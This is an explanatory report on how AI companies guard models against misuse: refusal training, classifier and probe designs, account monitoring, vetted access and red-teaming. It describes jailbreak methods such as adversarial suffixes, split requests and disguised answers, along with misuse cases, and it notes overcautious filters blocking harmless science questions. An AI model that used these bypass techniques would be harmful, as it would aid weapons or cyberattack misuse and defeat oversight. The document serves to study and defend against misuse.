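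Finally, an attacker can automate the search for prompts that work. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to search for strings of characters that made a cooperative opening more likely, which exploits the same weakness in the first few words. The strings looked like gibberish, but they also worked on closed models whose weights the researchers had never seen. They got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 up to 88% of the time, from GPT-4 up to 54%, and from Claude 2 only about 2%. Filters can spot gibberish fairly easily, so newer attackers such as GPT-Red use a language model to write readable prompts and improve them after each failure.

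Searching for a prompt that gets past a model's refusals can be cheap. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. Their prompts about misinformation worked every time on the models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time on those from Google and OpenAI. Prices and models have changed since, but attackers still have one economic advantage, because they need only one variation that works and the defender has to pay for refusing them all.

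Simply repeating a refused prompt sometimes gets an answer. A program picks each fragment of an answer partly at random, so a model that refuses a prompt nine times may answer it the tenth.

### What current models score on their own

Companies measure refusal training by attacking the model on its own. On OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap comes partly from the choice of prompts, which automated attackers wrote to defeat earlier models. OpenAI has similar sets for biology and violence. It took half of the prompts in each set from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, to check that Astra had learned something more general than the attacks in its training. This is a sensible control, and Astra still refused at a high rate. But OpenAI built both attackers, and they may share blind spots that an outsider doesn't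 have.

A fixed list of prompts also doesn't change when the model refuses, so OpenAI runs a second test in which the attackers adapt over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts, which is much stricter than averaging the results. If a model resisted each attempt independently with probability 0.99, it would pass about 90% of the time with ten attempts and only 37% with a hundred.

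On an earlier version of this test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, and it described the results as directional rather than definitive. One reason for caution is that another AI system grades the answers, and with a large budget, a single grading mistake can turn a pass into a failure. In September, Astra did better than its predecessors against attackers quite different from the ones it had trained with. This is stronger evidence than the newer 91.5% figure.

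A newer model can lose some of these gains. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor. For one test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, asked models to help get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. With the biology classifiers off, earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

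SecureBio, an outside tester, told OpenAI about the lapse on October 30, and by November 6 it had an updated version that refused 100% of the requests. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused every request throughout, because the classifiers caught what the model let through. The lapse therefore never reached ordinary users, but the effect of OpenAI's refusal training on this task had nearly vanished from one model to the next.

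Some of the early version's failures also show why partial answers are hard to judge. SecureBio found that the model sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then kept helping. The swap lowers the immediate risk, and a grader who looked only for dangerous sequences might have passed the response. SecureBio counted it as a failure to refuse because the user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence.

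Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 over longer conversations. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results, but businesses that use the API write their own instructions, so their users may not get the same benefit. For Claude Mythos 5.2, thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noted that scores had slipped somewhat further but said most were still very high, and suspected that in many cases the model was right and the grading rules were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same weights as Mythos 5.2, so it shares any weakness in the trained refusals.

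These scores don't measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers. OpenAI estimated this for GPT-5.6 Sol by having the model rewrite the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations. It predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy and that about 70 in 100,000 would contain disallowed sexual content, up from 50 for GPT-5.5. These low rates suggest that accidental violations are rare, but they are weak evidence about determined attackers, who are rare in the traffic and may send only a few of the messages that matter.

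A refusal rate also counts every prompt equally. The 8.5% of attacks that got past Astra could be unrelated tricks that each worked once, or variations on a single trick that works nearly every time, which would amount to a universal jailbreak. A defender would want to know which prompts succeeded, what they had in common, if anything, and how useful the answers were before deciding how much the rest of the system has to catch.

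## Screening requests, answers and the model's internal activity

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals let through about one in twelve of the hostile cybersecurity prompts. Companies add classifiers to catch what a model's refusals miss. A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer, or the numbers the model computes while it works. Because the classifier is separate from the model, a company can retrain it when a new attack appears without changing the model.

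*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains step by step how Anthropic builds its classifiers, starting from a written list of rules. The company has since used and revised this method.

### From a list of rules to a classifier

The list, which Anthropic calls a constitution, sorts content into permitted and forbidden categories. In the paper's chemical-weapons example, the permitted categories include common medications and high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers found the permitted categories essential for limiting false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). Without them, a classifier can learn to flag anything about chemistry.

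The researchers then generated training examples from the list, using a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse. It wrote requests covering every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals.

Next, the researchers translated the examples, paraphrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifier would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. They also had a model invent new attacks, including very long ones and ones spread over several messages, and added a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors.

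Finally, they fine-tuned existing language models on the labelled examples to make the classifiers. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation all improved the results. To choose the scores that trigger a block, they tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false positives.

The system is fairly easy to change because it starts from a list. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it described the list's harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and checked that the retrained classifier still caught harmful and dual-use research.

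### Checking the request and the answer

The 2025 system used an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier scored the whole prompt before the model replied. The researchers trained it to block prompts about forbidden topics. They also trained it to block prompts in which the user tried to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

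After each fragment of text the model wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If an estimate passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer there.

The researchers measured how much each part contributed by replaying a sample of attack prompts. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary refusal training, 2% when they added the input classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate without classifiers was low because many attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that even a model without safeguards didn't give a useful answer.

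### What the first tests showed

To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, a company that runs programs that pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. The researchers' central estimate of the time spent on red-teaming was 4,720 hours, and the paper's figure of more than 3,000 hours comes from the low end of their estimate.

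Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none contained more than five answers in full detail. Many of the better attacks exploited the grading. Some attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to write such long answers that some of the text was bound to match the grader's checklist.

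One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a programming error let users receive up to 128 more fragments of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Defenders therefore have to test the software that blocks answers as well as the classifier.

The early version was also far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website. Blocking that much makes almost any attack harder, so the 3,000 hours are weak evidence about how well a usable system would resist attack.

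Sharma and colleagues therefore built a lighter version, with a list that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the unprotected model and less than 5% of the time against the protected one. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which is only about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. With a list covering all four kinds of weapon, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, which shows how quickly false positives increase as the list gets longer.

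Anthropic later acknowledged, in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that a bug bounty on the first generation had turned up one universal jailbreak.

### Why false alarms have to be so rare

An increase of 0.38 percentage points matters a great deal because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company handles 100 million exchanges and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges (90% recall) finds 900 of them. If it also blocks 0.05% of the harmless exchanges, it produces about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the blocked exchanges are harmful.

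With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the same classifier would still catch 900 harmful exchanges but produce about 380,000 false alarms. Making it more sensitive would also be a poor tradeoff. If lowering the threshold raised recall from 90% to 95% but doubled the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, the classifier would catch 50 more harmful exchanges and block 50,000 more harmless ones.

A single flag is therefore poor evidence that a user meant harm, which is a good reason to send a flagged question to a weaker model instead of banning the user. Developers also set their thresholds with this in mind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, but a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question as less than half as bad as a missed attack.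 This protects most users but makes security professionals more likely to be flagged by mistake.

A filter with a low average false-positive rate can still make a model much less useful to a biology student if its false positives are concentrated in biology. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the filter sent the question to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests that month, the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

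### Judging the answer together with the request

Anthropic kept attacking its own classifiers, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses. In one attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces scattered through a longer text, and the model puts them together. In the other, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. Both attacks work because the classifiers judge the prompt and the answer separately. The scattered request looks harmless until the model reassembles it, and the disguised answer looks harmless without the prompt.

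These disguises make the model's answers worse, because the model has to handle the disguise as well as the question. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, but its score fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, since it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

They solved this by replacing the separate checks with one exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the conversation that led to it. They didn't need a special training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it both the conversation and the answer.

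Paid attackers tested both designs using eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The older design had 13 of these in 695,000 attempts and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Four of the attacks on the older design answered all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

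The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing, however, because a larger model now had to process every answer.

### Sending only suspicious cases to the expensive check

Most conversations are obviously harmless, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade first screens every exchange with a classifier that uses little compute, then sends only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. Suppose the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second uses 50, and the first stage escalates 5% of traffic. The average is then 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per exchange, compared with 50 for running the second stage on everything.

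The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one uses only a little extra computing and the user doesn't notice it. But it must miss few harmful exchanges, because the second stage never checks what the first one lets through. If the first stage caught 95% of harmful exchanges and the second caught 90% of those, the system would catch only 85.5%. Anthropic therefore set its first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks from its internal testing.

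Anthropic's first cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, in large part because its second-stage classifier was newer and more efficient. It resisted jailbreaks about as well, with five high-risk vulnerabilities found in 569,000 attempts. Experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The first stage cost about a third as much per request as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The second stage therefore added only about 30% to the cost of the first, which made up 77% of the total. Any large further saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

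### Reading the model's internal activity

Activation classifiers, also called probes, need so little compute because they reuse calculations the model has already made. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each fragment. These activations encode much of the information the model has extracted from the text, and a probe takes them as its input instead of processing the text again.

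The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*score = σ(w · x + b)*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much computation this takes for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per fragment. Running the separate 4-billion-parameter version as a classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

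A probe that works in real time has to score every fragment of a conversation, but each training label describes the whole conversation. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 50%, since half of the conversations that begin that way carry the harmful label. The researchers instead gave the most weight to the fragments where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe could then score the opening as harmless and still receive a heavy penalty for a confident mistake. They also averaged scores over 16 fragments during training so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block. Without these two changes, the probe did considerably worse.

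The best probe stopped jailbreaks almost as well as a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their mistakes were less similar than those of two separate classifiers, so one often caught what the other missed.

### The finished system

The final design runs a probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a Haiku-based classifier also scores the exchange, and the system decides based on a weighted average of the two scores. The paper compares this design with the three earlier ones.

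| System | Computing cost (two-classifier design = 100) | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The paper reports that the final system uses 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, the most computationally demanding of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the original two-classifier design. According to Anthropic, the final system uses about 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the system published in 2025.

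The researchers measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first generation's original figure of 0.38%. But the two-classifier design in the table refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the final system. The two intermediate systems also refused fewer requests than the final one.

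In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no universal jailbreak. This is the best result of the four systems, but the numbers are small. At the two-classifier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and at the exchange classifier's rate about two. The results are therefore good evidence that the final system is more robust than the original, but little evidence that it is more robust than the other two. The bigger achievement is that it kept at least the same protection while using a small fraction of the compute.

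### Where activation classifiers fail

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers, because an attacker can choose the words in a prompt but has much less control over the model's internal activity. Google's results were more mixed. Kramár and his co-authors built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since added such probes to Gemini.

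A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt worked tolerably on short requests but missed 99% of the attacks hidden in prompts of around a million fragments, because one harmful sentence barely changes an average over so many. The researchers cut the misses on these long prompts to about 3% by scoring windows of ten fragments and using the highest score. They could also have trained the older kind of probe on very long prompts, but that cost 22 times as much.

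The improved probe still missed 26% of the attacks that escalated over several messages and 42% of the requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 14% and 21% on the same tests but was far more expensive to run.

Kramár and colleagues therefore also recommend a cascade, though it differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe allows exchanges with very low scores and blocks those with very high ones, and a language model decides the rest. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error rate than the probe or Flash alone, and cost far less than sending Flash everything. The margins of error were wide, though, and the researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting.

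Probes can also fail by accident. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo causes a large change in the activations at the misspelled word, but the change fades quickly over the following text. Many probes, including some that companies use to detect prompt injection, read only the last position in the prompt. A typo near the end could therefore affect their scores more than one at the beginning, even though the user's meaning is the same. Scoring many positions should reduce this risk but may add others, since taking the highest score gives a single odd stretch of text more influence.

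### OpenAI's design

OpenAI also uses a first stage that takes little compute and a more careful second stage. Its first stage is a topical classifier that checks for a subject, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. An attacker who wants to avoid OpenAI's second stage therefore has to hide the whole subject, which is probably harder than hiding bad intent. However, a lot of legitimate biology and security work also goes to the second stage.

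On Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs two versions of the topical classifier. One uses the model's activations, and the other is an updated form of the classifier from earlier models. If either flags a conversation, the system sends it to the safety reasoner.

Sol and Terra also have the activation classifiers that can pause an answer, but Luna, the smallest model, doesn't. A false alarm is less disruptive when it pauses an answer than when it blocks it immediately, because the answer resumes if a separate check finds nothing wrong. OpenAI can therefore make the activation classifiers fairly sensitive.

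OpenAI tested the system on examples that experts had checked, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of rarer behaviour. The table shows the system's recall on these examples.

| | Requests | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

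Checking both requests and answers caught about five percentage points more of the biology cases than checking answers alone, but less than one point more of the cybersecurity cases. The two checks missed 25.1% and 20.2% of the cybersecurity cases, so if their mistakes had been independent, together they would have caught about 95%. They actually caught 80.6%, which suggests that they mostly missed the same cases. This may be because cybersecurity requests and their answers often look like ordinary programming.

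These figures probably understate how many harmful requests the system catches in normal use, since OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases. Recall should also be judged alongside the false-positive rate, because a system that blocked everything would have perfect recall. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they also cause problems for harmless users.

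With Astra, OpenAI began screening for unauthorised actions by the model itself. Classifiers check the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop a task in progress. OpenAI may then ask a ChatGPT or Codex user to review the action before the model continues, but on the API the task stops.

### What screening misses

A classifier only covers the subjects on its list. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic listed three blocked areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning. By September, it also listed classifiers for frontier AI development and for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. None of these covers a request for help with a romance scam, so the model itself has to refuse it. Classifiers also don't protect against a new kind of threat until somebody notices it, adds it to the list and retrains them.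 Companies could add more subjects, but each one brings more false alarms.

Disguised content remains a problem even for subjects on the list. The exchange classifier helps when the disguise is explained somewhere in the conversation, but it helps less when the attacker rewords the request so thoroughly that nothing in it looks harmful. Anthropic's system also uses a smaller model to check a larger one, so the larger model may understand a disguise that the smaller one can't. A probe partly avoids this problem because it uses the larger model's own activations, but Google's results on requests rewritten as stories show that the signal can still be too weak.

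The hardest case is a harmful task that the attacker splits into many innocent-looking requests. Some of the attackers Anthropic recruited through HackerOne tried this. A classifier that scores one conversation at a time can be right about every conversation and still miss the attack. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because each request may be identical to one from an honest student or engineer. For Astra, OpenAI has therefore given its monitors access to earlier conversations from accounts it considers high-risk.

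## Monitoring accounts and verifying users

Companies look for patterns across all of an account's activity to catch attacks split over many conversations. They also loosen limits for some users who prove who they are and what they work on.

### From a flag to a ban

An account's history helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company investigates any account with five flagged requests. An attacker who sends 50 harmful requests has a 98% chance of reaching five flags, even if the classifier catches only 20% of harmful requests. An honest user who sends 1,000 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of reaching five. But specialists can trigger many more false alarms. A virologist whose ordinary questions set off the classifier 1% of the time would collect about ten flags in 1,000 requests, about as many as the attacker.

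OpenAI therefore looks at what the flagged requests have in common. It bans malicious activity, but it may also act against dual-use work when it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits or to get practical laboratory instructions that its policy forbids. A human reviews some cases. When the evidence wouldn't justify a ban, OpenAI can take milder steps, such as the stricter refusal boundary. It still calls account enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

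Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3%. The higher reversal rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously. The reversals come to less than 0.4% of the bans, but the true error rate could be higher because some wrongly banned users never appeal. The number of bans is also a poor measure of dangerous misuse, since it includes people who broke the rules on where Anthropic offers its service, and one operator can create thousands of fake accounts.

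### Users hidden behind a business

OpenAI does not require businesses to use the safety identifiers that show which of their customers sent a request. Honest businesses have a good reason to use them, since they protect the business's other customers, but a business that resells access to people OpenAI has excluded has an equally good reason to leave them out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several such resellers. One account that looked like a single user was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic also says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, while those customers thought they were using Kimi.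 Account-level review works badly here because an account's history mixes many people's activity.

### Vetted access for security work

OpenAI's programme for security professionals is called Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. OpenAI says individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. It requires the key because a verified account is worth stealing. It also turns off passwords and emailed login codes for these users, so someone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account. Organisations apply separately and may have to describe their security work.

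The programme's two tiers show how the model's own refusals differ from the screening around it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removed system-level screening that can block legitimate defensive work, but left the model's trained refusals in place. On a set of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing logins, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% under ordinary settings and 2.0% with Blue. For the higher tier, Daybreak Red, OpenAI had to train another version of the model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95.0%. The test measures how willing a model is to respond, and is much less informative about the quality of its work.

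The tiers now differ by model as well:

| | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

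Blue customers can currently use GPT-6 Astra only with standard safeguards, so they don't get the performance it showed in OpenAI's September tests, when it completed 92% of exploit demonstrations with Blue. OpenAI says it is working on extending the looser safeguards to them for Astra.

The looser settings are off until an approved user turns them on, and approved users may use them only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI forbids them to resell the access or build it into a product for customers. Some blocks remain even for Red users.

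### Vetted access to Mythos and to biology

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). In June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

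When Mythos 5 replaced the preview that month, Anthropic lifted the safeguards by subject. Glasswing partners got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for biology researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. Lifting only some safeguards for each group limits what a thief or a dishonest employee can do with any one account.

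According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for access through a Cyber Verification Program, which covers Mythos 5.2 and unlocks advanced security work on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a separate programme for life scientists, which enrolled its first participants around August.

OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution must also have channels for reporting misconduct, review who has access, and name someone to watch for insider threats. It must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

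In return, approved researchers can get help that OpenAI's monitors may otherwise block, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Researchers must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, and that access is also limited to eligible institutions.

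### What the monitoring has caught

In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used Claude to carry out cyberattacks autonomously. In its September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, it says this use of AI has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, and rebuilt any that had been detected.

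Some cases would have been nearly impossible to catch by reading conversations one at a time. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the users thought they were talking to humans. A Russian buyer used Claude to arrange purchases of goods with military uses, and each price request and supplier search looked routine.

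A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and split the work over many sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that ran without Claude.

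### The biological cases

The same report contains five cases of biology research that, according to Anthropic, could support weapons development. Anthropic says it knows of no other company that has published such evidence from its own platform.

The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have changed how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead.

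In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. This is fairly good evidence that blocking such work on stronger models can reduce harm even when the user stays on the platform.

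The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. A customer of the relay described above had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins, most of it with stated medical aims. One researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports for a national programme. Anthropic's classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, so it mostly did not block this work. Anthropic banned those accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions.

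None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim that they meant harm. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, which protects the scientists but prevents outsiders from checking its judgment.

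### Undetected cases

Published cases show that a kind of misuse happens and roughly how it works, but not how common it is, because a company can only count what it detects. The five cases above would mean about ten in total if Anthropic detects half of them, and about a hundred if it detects one in twenty. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and says they aren't typical.

The same problem affects the report's most encouraging finding, that Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of distillation. The safeguards may have worked, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Fable had also been on sale for only a few months. The safeguards do seem to have discouraged employees of the Chinese company Zhipu, who tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up when the safeguards got in the way. They moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's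 leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, backed by data retention. It had adopted both policies before it published the report, so the report isn't a neutral test of them. But outsiders have made the same argument, including Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026) that only trusted researchers should have access to such tools.

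An identity check alone might have approved several of the researchers in Anthropic's cases, who had real institutions, grants and plausible medical aims. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of employees believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Vetting therefore has to cover the institution and its government as well as the applicant, because even an honest applicant may not know the real purpose of the work.

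### Privacy and data retention

The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide its content, which is the strongest practical argument for Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

Forrester, an advisory firm, objected in June that businesses with zero-retention agreements had no way to opt out of the rule. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at the data, doesn't train models on it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases. Customers still have to trust Anthropic to keep these promises, and a law firm or hospital may have promised its own clients that nobody would store their information.

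The planned system that keeps the data on customers' own servers would ease this conflict. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets some Cyber Verification Program customers who already had zero retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. Some users with the loosest safeguards are therefore also among the hardest to monitor, so Anthropic relies more heavily on vetting them well.

### Legitimate researchers without an institution

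Vetting by institution excludes people whose institution hasn't signed up. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a virologist in Taiwan writes that researchers there often pay for their own accounts because their universities have no budget for them. The virologist had asked whether infected cells change in acidity as a virus replicates, and OpenAI's system blocked the answer. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, also on a personal account, proposes checking individuals' backgrounds, transcripts and publications once a year.

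These few complaints from annoyed users don't show how many researchers are in this position. But the rule they object to exists, and it is stricter than the one for cybersecurity, where individuals can at least apply for Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's biology terms rely on an employer to supervise the researcher, and an individual has nobody to do that. The rule most hurts small laboratories and poorer countries, which could gain a lot from a cheap research assistant.

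### Stolen access and new accounts

Vetting and bans both assume that the person behind an account stays the same. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI access keys from companies they broke into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To a monitoring system, that traffic looked like it came from a legitimate customer. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group also reached the restricted Mythos model by using a contractor's access and guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits.

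Banned users also come back. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Bans delay such an operator and cost them some money, but they don't end the operation unless the company can link each new account to the old ones.

Others spread their work over several companies, so each sees only part of it. The dating studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies, which helps after the fact. Sharing wasn't an option with a Chinese researcher who built software for attacking air defences and ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, because no company monitors a self-hosted model or can ban its user's account.

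## Testing whether the safeguards hold

A company can test its refusals, classifiers and account checks separately, but an attacker has to get past all of them together. To find out whether someone can, the company has people attack the whole system, which is called red-teaming. The result depends heavily on who attacks and how. In July 2026, researchers tried 1,500 different attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and found none that worked reliably, but the UK AI Security Institute had already gotten past the model's safeguards before its release.

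### Choosing the attacker

A safeguard that stops a novice copying prompts from a forum may do little to slow a specialist with a month to spare and custom software. The tester therefore decides on the simulated attacker's skill, time and budget before starting, ideally to match the people in the company's threat model.

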